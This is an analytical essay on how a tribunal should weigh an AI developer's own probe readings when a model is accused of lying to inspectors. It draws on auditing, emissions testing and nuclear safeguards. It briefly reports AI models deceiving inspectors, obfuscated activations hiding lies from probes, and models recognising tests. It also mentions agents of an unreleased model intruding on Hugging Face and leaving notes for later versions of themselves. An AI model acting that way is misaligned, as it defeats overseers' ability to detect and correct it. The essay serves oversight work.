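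The closest measurement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places. The engineers found that 44.3 per cent of readings broke the legal limit. The share reported by the auditors was 28.8 percentage points lower, so they had recorded at least 65 per cent of violations (28.8 divided by 44.3) as compliant.

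Some of these reports were truth-independent. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that they hadn't taken all of them. Their figures for airborne particles also clustered just below the limit, where 73 per cent of them fell, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' figures. A tribunal could check whether the scores a developer reports cluster in the same way just below the threshold for a flag.

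The researchers then changed the arrangement for about half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had engineers recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that r depends heavily on the arrangement people work under, not just on their character.

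| Setting | Unfavourable results reported as favourable | LR of a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, factory pays the auditor | at least 65% | at most 1.5 |
| Gujarat, after the reforms | roughly 14% or more | at most about 7 |
| Antidepressant trials | 31% | 3.2 |

For a probe with a miss rate of 5 per cent, the 65 per cent figure would correspond to an r₁ of about 0.63. But before the experiment, Gujarat's regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator made little use of them. An AI developer that expects a court to examine its records has more reason to be careful. The figures show that an r₁ of 0.2 isn't an extreme assumption, but they can't establish that value for a particular company.

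### Volkswagen's laboratory results

A test can also mislead when the tester is neutral. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

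*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that neither the manufacturer's own checks nor the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) laboratory tests revealed Volkswagen's excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by putting portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving on ordinary roads. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault, and admitted to using a defeat device only after regulators demanded an explanation.

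One scandal isn't enough to estimate how often companies cheat. Yacobucci lists other companies that the EPA has accused of using such devices since 1973, including seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998, but the list doesn't show how many companies cheated without getting caught or how many never cheated. The Volkswagen case is more useful for estimating s, the chance that two tests share a fault. The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but it tested cars in conditions that the software could recognise. An outsider who tests an AI model only in scenarios the model recognises as tests has the same problem. Measuring the model in ordinary use would fix this.

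### Blind proficiency tests

A tribunal or regulator could also measure the accused developer's own error rate with a blind proficiency test. An outsider would give the developer cases to which the outsider already knows the answers, without revealing which cases are tests. The outsider might train some models to lie to inspectors about a chosen subject and leave others honest. The developer would put all of them through its usual procedure, from selecting traces to writing the report.

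The share of planted lies that the developer reports as clear is an estimate of r₁ + (1 − r₁)β, the denominator of the discounted LR, so the fact-finder doesn't need to estimate r₁ and β separately. The share of honest models that the developer reports as clear is an estimate of the numerator. Including honest models also exposes a developer that catches the lies only by flagging everything.

If the chance of a wrongly clear report is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent planted cases is

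P(no wrongly clear reports) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A set of cases with no mistakes shows with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.05 only if the chance of that result is at most 0.05 when p is 0.05. The chance is 0.95⁵⁸, or 0.051, with 58 cases and 0.048 with 59. The developer therefore has to get 59 out of 59 right, the same minimum that Gao calculated for false alarms. If it makes one mistake, it needs 93 cases to support the same conclusion.

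| Planted breaches, all reported correctly | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | LR of a clear report at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.7 |
| 29 | 10% | 9.7 |
| 59 | 5% | 19 |
| 299 | 1% | 95 |

The last column assumes that the developer correctly clears 95 per cent of honest models. These LRs are cautious because they use the highest error rate that is plausible given the results. A fact-finder who initially treated every error rate as equally likely would expect an error rate of about 1.6 per cent after 59 correct reports, giving an LR of 58. Small tests can also be useful. In the inspectors' case, the assumed chance of a clear report after a breach was 0.24, and a developer with that error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 11 out of 11 right.

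The main difficulty is that a developer may behave better in a test than in a dispute. In a test, someone else planted the lie, so the developer loses nothing by reporting it and has no motive to hide a flag or rerun the probe. Suppose that r₁ is 0.2 in a real dispute, with 0.05 due to innocent design faults and 0.15 due to motive. A test that the developer recognises would detect only the design faults, and would give an LR of 9.8 instead of the correct 4.0.

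The Gujarat experiment suggests how large this difference can be. Auditors who knew that engineers might recheck their work wrongly cleared roughly 14 per cent of violations, while those who didn't know wrongly cleared at least 65 per cent. Awareness of the checks explains only part of the gap, because the first group worked under a reformed system in which they were also paid differently and couldn't lose a client over an unfavourable report. But anyone who measured the auditors' honesty only under that system would have badly overestimated it elsewhere.

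Keeping the test blind helps, but only partly. A regulator could send planted cases in the same form as its routine inquiries, so staff would have to treat each one as potentially real. But the regulator couldn't disguise an accusation against the company's main product, because the developer would know which model was at stake. Goyal and colleagues found instructed lies easier to detect than lies a model tells unprompted, and the same may be true of planted lies.

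A good result therefore sets only a lower limit on the error rate in a dispute. A bad result is more conclusive, because a developer that wrongly clears planted lies when it faces no penalty is unlikely to do better when it faces one.

### Remeasuring a sample of the developer's records

Nuclear inspectors have long had to rely on figures from the party they are checking. Plant operators measure and declare their own nuclear material, and inspectors independently remeasure some of it. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* explains that if the two sets of figures don't differ significantly, the inspectors use the operator's data to work out whether any material is missing. The inspectors' sample gives them a reason to trust the operator's records.

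Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, describe two tests that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. One looks at each item separately and raises an alarm if the operator's figure exceeds the inspector's by more than about three standard deviations of the expected measurement error. The other, the D statistic, looks for a pattern across the whole sample:

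D = N × Σ(Oⱼ − Iⱼ) / n

Here Oⱼ is the operator's figure for item j, Iⱼ is the inspector's, n is the number of items remeasured, and N is the number in the whole group. D is the average difference scaled up to the group, so it estimates how much the operator has overstated the total.

Suppose an operator declares 200 containers holding 1 kg of plutonium each, but has secretly taken 40 g from every one. The theft totals 8 kg, the amount the agency treats as significant. Inspectors remeasure 20 containers, with measurement errors of the size used in one of Burr and colleagues' simulations. A single container would raise an alarm only if it appeared to be about 150 g short, so testing the containers one by one would catch the theft about 23 per cent of the time. D would average 8 kg, just above its alarm level of 7.5 kg, so testing D would catch the theft about 58 per cent of the time. *The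 effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes D as better at detecting small falsifications spread across many items.

Remeasuring all 200 containers would lower D's alarm level to about 3.7 kg. Further measurements with the same calibration could never lower it below about 3.1 kg, because part of the error is systematic, affecting every measurement in an inspection the same way. If the operator had instead emptied eight containers completely, a random sample of 20 would miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time.

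An AI version could compare probe readings instead of plutonium weights. The developer would declare a reading for every run in an archive, and an outsider would draw a random sample, recompute the activations from verified model weights and run the developer's probe on them. The two readings should be almost identical, so even a small difference would need an explanation. If the outsider's check flagged 50 of the sampled runs and the developer had declared ten of those clear, the developer would have misreported 20 per cent of the flagged runs. This would directly measure one component of r₁. With only 50 flagged runs, the plausible range for the misreporting rate is about 11 to 33 per cent, which corresponds to an LR from 6.2 down to 2.7.

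The outsider could also run a probe of its own, to check for a lenient design. Suppose it samples 500 runs from an archive of 10,000. It flags 40 that the developer declared clear and clears 15 that the developer declared flagged. The net difference is 25 runs, so

D = 10,000 × 25 / 500 = 500

The archive would contain about 500 more flagged runs than the developer had declared. If the two probes were equally strict and disagreed only by chance, D would have a standard deviation of about 150, so a D of 500 would raise an alarm.

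But the outsider's probe might just be stricter. To find out, the two sides would have to compare their probes on runs that nobody disputes, preferably before any accusation. Nuclear inspectors estimate normal measurement error from earlier inspections, and Burr and colleagues found that two previous inspections with two items each were probably too few. Three to five inspections with ten items each are usually feasible. A regulator that made its first comparison only after a dispute began would have no such history.

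This method is less artificial than a proficiency test, because the developer makes its declarations before it knows which runs the outsider will check. But it can't detect a lie in a run that the developer left out of the archive. It also can't detect an error that affects both sides equally, because D measures only the difference between them. If obfuscated activations made both probes read clear, D would be zero no matter how many runs the outsider checked. A good match between the two sets of readings is therefore a reason to lower r, but not o or s.

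## What should a tribunal do when the discount is uncertain?

Proficiency tests can narrow the range of plausible values for r, but a tribunal will often have to decide before anyone has run one. It may not need an exact figure, because it can work out how large r could be before the developer's report stopped affecting the decision.

### The break-even value of r

Suppose a regulator has suspended the model in the inspectors' case and will lift the suspension only if it is 90 per cent sure that the developer complied. That means odds of 9 to 1, so a regulator who starts at even odds needs an LR of at least 9 from the developer's clear report. In general,

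required LR = required odds / prior odds

If r₀ and r₁ are equal and L is the required LR, the report is just strong enough when

(1 − α) + αr = L × [β + (1 − β)r]

Solving for r gives

break-even r = [(1 − α) − Lβ] / [L(1 − β) − α]

With both error rates at 0.05 and L at 9, this is (0.95 − 0.45) / (8.55 − 0.05), or about 0.06. If r is any higher, the report alone isn't enough to lift the suspension. A dispute between the two sides over whether r is 0.2 or 0.3 therefore wouldn't affect the outcome.

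The break-even value depends heavily on the other evidence and on how sure the tribunal has to be.

| Prior odds of compliance | Break-even r if compliance must be more likely than not | If it must be 75% probable | If it must be 90% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | no report needed | no report needed | 0.40 |
| 1 to 1 | any r below 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 | none is low enough |

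In the last cell the required LR is 36, and the probe would deserve only 19 even if a neutral party had run it.

The table assumes that the developer has to prove its compliance. In most civil cases the accuser has to prove the breach, which makes the developer's task much easier. Suppose the accuser must show that breach is 90 per cent probable, and its evidence has brought the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of breach. The developer only has to bring those odds below 9 to 1. That takes an LR of 2.1, which its report would have as long as r is no higher than 0.43. So under a 90 per cent standard, a developer needs far better evidence to obtain clearance than to resist a penalty.

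Other doubts also lower the break-even value of r. For an LR of 9, a developer in breach must get a clear report no more than about 10.6 per cent of the time, and the probe's ordinary misses already account for 5 percentage points of that. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a lying model has obfuscated activations, which hide 90 per cent of its lies, the break-even value falls from 0.06 to 0.014.

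The misreporting rates from other fields are well above 0.06. The rate was 31 per cent for antidepressant trials, and roughly 14 per cent for Gujarat's auditors even after the reforms. Neither figure is about AI developers, but a tribunal shouldn't assume that r is below 0.06 without evidence about the particular developer. A record of 29 planted lies, all reported correctly, would be enough evidence if the developer were as careful in a dispute as in a test.

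### Stating a range of likelihood ratios

When the parties disagree about r, the tribunal could give a range of LRs instead of one figure. If the developer argues for an r of 0.02 and the inspectors for 0.38, the LR is 14 on the developer's figure and 2.4 on the inspectors'. In a case that starts at even odds and is decided by which side is more probably right, both LRs favour the developer, so the tribunal can leave the disagreement unresolved. In the suspension case, the break-even LR of 9 falls inside the range, so the parties have to argue about whether r is low enough for the LR to reach 9.

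A range that straddles the break-even point doesn't settle the case, though, and a tribunal could pick whichever end gives the result it prefers. To get one figure, it should average the values of r rather than the LRs, for the same reason as with an undisclosed number of probes. If r is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, the LR is 4.0, whereas the midpoint of the LR range is about 8.

Ranges also suit some fact-finders better than others. Posner (1999), then chief judge of a US federal appeals court, uses Bayes' theorem throughout *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* to analyse legal rules, but opposes teaching it to juries or judges, predicting "endless confusion". A specialist regulator could reasonably publish its range, while a jury would probably do better with a plain explanation of how a developer in breach might still have obtained a clear report.

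### A fixed ceiling

A legislature or regulator could avoid arguments over the discount by setting a maximum LR for evidence that nobody outside the company has replicated. A maximum of 5 would treat every developer as though it had at least a 20 per cent chance of reporting a clear reading after a breach. Developers would know in advance how much their evidence could count, and would gain nothing by advertising a more accurate probe. They would have a strong reason to invite replication, because two clear readings can together give an LR of 15 even with a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault.

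A ceiling ignores differences between developers. A developer that had correctly reported 59 planted lies in blind tests would get no more credit than one that had never let anyone check its work, so neither would have a reason to improve its procedures beyond the level the ceiling assumes. A default weight that a developer could raise by producing such results would keep most of the predictability and restore the incentive to improve.

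A ceiling should apply to the combined weight of all the developer's unreplicated evidence on one question, apart from admissions. If it applied to each item separately, a developer could submit three probe readings, each with an LR of 5, and claim a combined LR of 125. A ceiling would also be hard to enforce on a jury. Posner doubts that jurors can disregard evidence because a judge tells them to, and limiting how much weight they give it is at least as difficult.

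### Excluding the evidence until someone replicates it

A stricter tribunal could refuse to consider a clear report until an outsider had reproduced it. This seems to discard relevant information, since a fact-finder who correctly weighs a report with an LR of 4.0 can't do worse on average by having it.

Excluding the evidence can help a fact-finder who would weigh it incorrectly. Suppose that 1,100 developers face accusations, that 100 of them complied, and that the tribunal decides for whichever side is more probably right. With r at 0.2, 96 compliant developers and 240 in breach would submit clear reports. If the tribunal accepted the LR of 19, it would find for all 336 and get 244 cases wrong, made up of the 240 in breach and the four compliant developers with flagged readings. If it excluded the reports, it would find against everyone and get 100 wrong, the same number as if it correctly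 used an LR of 4.0.

Excluding the reports no longer helps when the prior odds of compliance are higher. If 100 of 300 developers had complied, admitting the reports would lead to 52 mistakes, while excluding them would lead to 100. In this example, exclusion beats naive acceptance only when the prior odds are between 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, because outside that range a naive tribunal and a careful one reach the same verdict. Posner also cites experimental evidence that jurors give statistical evidence too little weight, but they may still fail to allow for who produced it.

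Exclusion can also be justified when everyone reasons well. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) describes a defendant who is accused of robbing a shop at 10 pm and has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20 pm. The video is mild evidence of innocence, since he would have had barely enough time to make the drive. But the jury also draws conclusions from his decision to show it. If jurors think only a careful criminal would have arranged such an alibi, the video will hurt him. An innocent defendant who fears this may withhold the video, while a guilty one who expects the jury to trust it may show it. If jurors do trust it, the video pushes them toward the wrong verdict, although nobody has reasoned badly.

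Bull and Watson show that this can happen when a piece of evidence is weak compared with what the litigant privately knows, and that the possible harm then exceeds the possible benefit. Suppose the developer's staff know of something, such as a worrying message from an engineer, that is ten times as likely after a breach as after compliance. If the tribunal believed that only developers with such a secret would offer a clear report, it could cut the report's likelihood ratio (LR) from 4.0 to 0.4. If an outsider had replicated the reading and the LR was 15, the same belief would cut it to 1.5, so a compliant developer could still safely submit the report, which is a good argument for waiting for replication.

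The problem depends on the two sides misjudging each other. Bull and Watson accept that a court can be more lenient if the two sides' expectations are likely to match, and they note that lawyers worry less about misleading evidence when a judge decides without a jury. A regulator that handles many cases and explains how it treats clear reports would remove much of the problem. Ordering every accused developer to run the same test would remove more of it, because the decision to submit a result would no longer reveal anything.

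Their model also supports a milder option than exclusion. A court can sometimes do better by admitting two documents only together, so that a litigant can't produce one and leave the jury guessing about the other. A tribunal could likewise admit a clear reading only with the log of every probe the developer ran on the disputed activations and the rule it used to choose the traces.

American courts already screen some evidence made for a lawsuit. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* concerned whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. In its 1995 ruling, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit gave great weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the litigation or had formed their opinions in order to testify. If they had formed their opinions to testify, they needed some other objective sign that their method was sound, such as peer review.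 The court made an exception for fields like fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts.

By that reasoning, a probe the developer was already using to monitor its models deserves more weight than one it built after the inspectors complained, because it couldn't have designed the older probe to win this dispute. But the older probe still came from the developer, which had commercial reasons to want reassuring results even before anyone accused it.

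Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it couldn't take effect before December 2027. The rule would stop a developer from simply handing a jury the output of a probe, but a developer that called its own engineer to explain the output would face the same test for experts as it does now.

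### When a developer refuses access or loses records

An adverse inference from missing evidence can count against either side. Posner's example is a plaintiff who was hit by a bus and whose only evidence is that the defendant owns 51 per cent of the buses on the road. A court would naturally suspect that the plaintiff either investigated and found that another company was responsible, or never investigated. If both sides searched thoroughly and found nothing more, that suspicion goes away. A tribunal likewise has to ask what a compliant developer could have produced.

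The leading international ruling on evidence in one side's hands is the Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but argued that Albania must have known about them, whoever laid them. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that a state's control of its waters doesn't by itself prove such knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But because exclusive control often leaves the victim without direct proof, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

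The Court looked at what Albania had done and at what its coastguards could have seen. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait. When the British found the minefield, Albania protested about their ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The Court sent its own experts to the coast to test at night whether lookouts could have spotted a blacked-out boat. It concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

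The ruling fits the likelihood ratio well. Because the developer controls the weights and activations, the inspectors would lack direct evidence of the model's internal state whether or not it had lied, so that lack shouldn't count in the developer's favour. The developer's control doesn't count against it either, but how it uses that control can, as Albania's conduct did.

A developer's refusal of access is weak evidence of a breach while there are good innocent reasons to refuse, but the tribunal can strengthen that evidence by removing those reasons first. Suppose that 40 per cent of compliant developers would refuse to let an outsider examine the weights, mostly to protect trade secrets, and 50 per cent of developers in breach would refuse. A refusal then has an LR of 0.8. Now suppose the tribunal offers an arrangement in which the outsider can analyse the model but can't copy it. If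 only 10 per cent of compliant developers would still refuse, and the figure for those in breach stays at 50 per cent, the LR drops to 0.2.

A preservation letter does the same for missing records. On 3 August 2026, less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material. These include all material on the unreleased model that took part, OpenAI's internal investigation, earlier intrusions by its agents and the notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. They warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the destruction of evidence, if the matter reached court. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing, which gives the states another way to learn that a record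 once existed.

Suppose a company routinely deletes activations after 30 days. If nobody has asked it to keep them, they will be missing whether or not it broke a rule, so their absence has an LR of about 1. Once the company receives a letter asking it to keep them, it has good reason to suspend the deletions if it is compliant. If the records are then missing in 2 per cent of compliant cases, through accident or confusion, and in 10 per cent of breaches, their absence favours breach by 5 to 1, which would outweigh a report clearing the company with an LR of 4.0.

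The letter is a request from prosecutors, not a court order, and it doesn't accuse OpenAI of destroying anything. It also doesn't mention weights, activations or probes. A demand for all materials relating to the unreleased model arguably covers them, but a company could claim to have read it differently. A tribunal that expects a dispute about a model's internal state should list the exact version of the weights, the stored activations and the log of every probe run.

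The reason documents are missing matters as much as the fact that they are missing. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to report any loss of relevant documents immediately. For each document that no longer exists, the company must state who destroyed it, when, how and why. With those answers, a fact-finder could distinguish, for example, an automatic deletion in June from a manual one in September, and estimate the two probabilities in the ratio separately for each.

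### Ordinary weight, cross-examination and a rival expert

A tribunal could admit the developer's report, let the accuser attack it and weigh what is left, without adopting a special rule. The International Court of Justice treats evidence from governments similarly. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges kept the parts of ministers' and officials' sworn statements that went against their own state's interests and treated the rest "with great reserve". They gave no weight to witnesses' opinions about facts the witnesses didn't know directly. An engineer's belief that a model was sincere is arguably an opinion of that kind unless a tested method supports it.

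The International Court of Justice (2005) set out its approach more fully when the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) accused Uganda of invading it. The Court was cautious about material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it gave special attention to testimony that had survived cross-examination by experienced judges.

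The Court applied this to both sides. Uganda's army chief had sworn an affidavit, prepared with the case in mind, that the DRC held no Ugandan prisoners of war. The Court treated it with great reserve while "in no way impugning the honour or veracity" of the witness. It also distrusted an interview with a Congolese pilot, which a Congolese military security official had conducted more than three years after the events. But it relied on a statement by Uganda's own commander, who told a Ugandan judicial inquiry that his forces had captured the town of Beni in August 1998. The DRC proved the capture of Beni, but not that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on the other side of the country.

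These rulings support discounting a developer's evidence without accusing anyone of lying. They also suggest giving more weight to a reading that the developer logged during the inspection than to one it produced after the complaint. They don't specify how much weight a judge should take off when treating evidence with "great reserve", and judges can disagree about that. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* criticizes the Court for rejecting one item from a volume of Congolese evidence because it came from an interested source, while not treating other documents in the same volume as statements against interest when Uganda relied on them. If a tribunal states the break-even likelihood ratio and explains why it places the evidence above or below it, the losing side has something more definite to challenge.

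Cross-examination and a rival expert can raise the weight of a report as well as lower it. Posner would admit a statistical study that falls short of the usual academic threshold if its authors worked responsibly and it survived "a hammering from the opponent's expert". How much survival proves depends on how often the expert would have found a fault. Suppose the inspectors' expert would expose 60 per cent of truth-independent reports and never raises a false objection. If the expert finds nothing,

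LR = (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7.0

An expert who saw only the developer's written report might expose 10 per cent of such reports, which would raise the LR only from 4.0 to 4.3. To reach the LR of 9 that the suspension case requires, the expert would have to expose three quarters of them. Skilful questioning won't achieve that without the logs, the traces and access to the model. Questioning is also a poor way to find a bias that the witness doesn't know about, such as the forensic psychologists' adversarial allegiance.

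### The honest developer with no other defence

All of these policies burden developers who have done nothing wrong. An honest company may have no defence if the only evidence that could clear it is a reading of the model's activations and the tribunal discounts that reading because the company supplied it.

This objection is right about unreplicated evidence in the suspension case. A clear report with an LR of 4.0 moves the regulator from even odds to 80 per cent, which is never enough. The table shows what would happen to 100 compliant developers and 100 in breach, assuming the earlier 5 per cent chance of a shared fault.

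| How the regulator treats a clear report | Compliant developers cleared | Developers in breach cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the LR of 19 | 96 | 24 |
| Uses the LR of 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Requires an outsider's clear reading as well (LR 15) | 92 | 6 |

If a tribunal took developers at their word, it would clear 24 who had broken the rule. But if it discounted their word without seeking replication, it would fail every honest developer, including the 96 whose reports were correct. With replication, only 4 of those 96 would fail, so a tribunal that applies the discount has a duty to make replication possible. If the developer can't afford an outsider, or no outsider is willing to do the work, the tribunal should appoint an expert, as the International Court of Justice did when it sent naval officers to the Albanian coast.

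A developer that offers access should get some credit for the offer even if nobody accepts it. If compliant developers would offer full access three times as often as those in breach, the offer has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 3. Multiplied by the report's LR of 4.0, that gives 12, provided the two are independent, and the suspension could end. The offer deserves this credit only if the developer would have had to honour it, because a guilty developer risks nothing by making an offer it knows no one can accept.

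The objection is weaker where the accuser bears the burden of proof. If the odds of breach are even, the accuser has not shown that breach is more likely than not, so the developer wins without submitting anything. Most of the unfairness comes from legislators requiring developers to prove their own compliance. Legislators who impose that requirement should also fund the means of proof.

Some honest developers will still lose, for example because they deleted the model's weights on a normal schedule before anyone complained, leaving nothing for an outsider to test. The tribunal shouldn't draw an adverse inference from the deletion, but it also can't treat the developer's evidence as if an outsider had replicated it. It can adjust the remedy to reflect the doubt, for instance by allowing the developer to operate a replacement model under outside monitoring instead of penalizing it for a breach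 that nobody can now prove or disprove.
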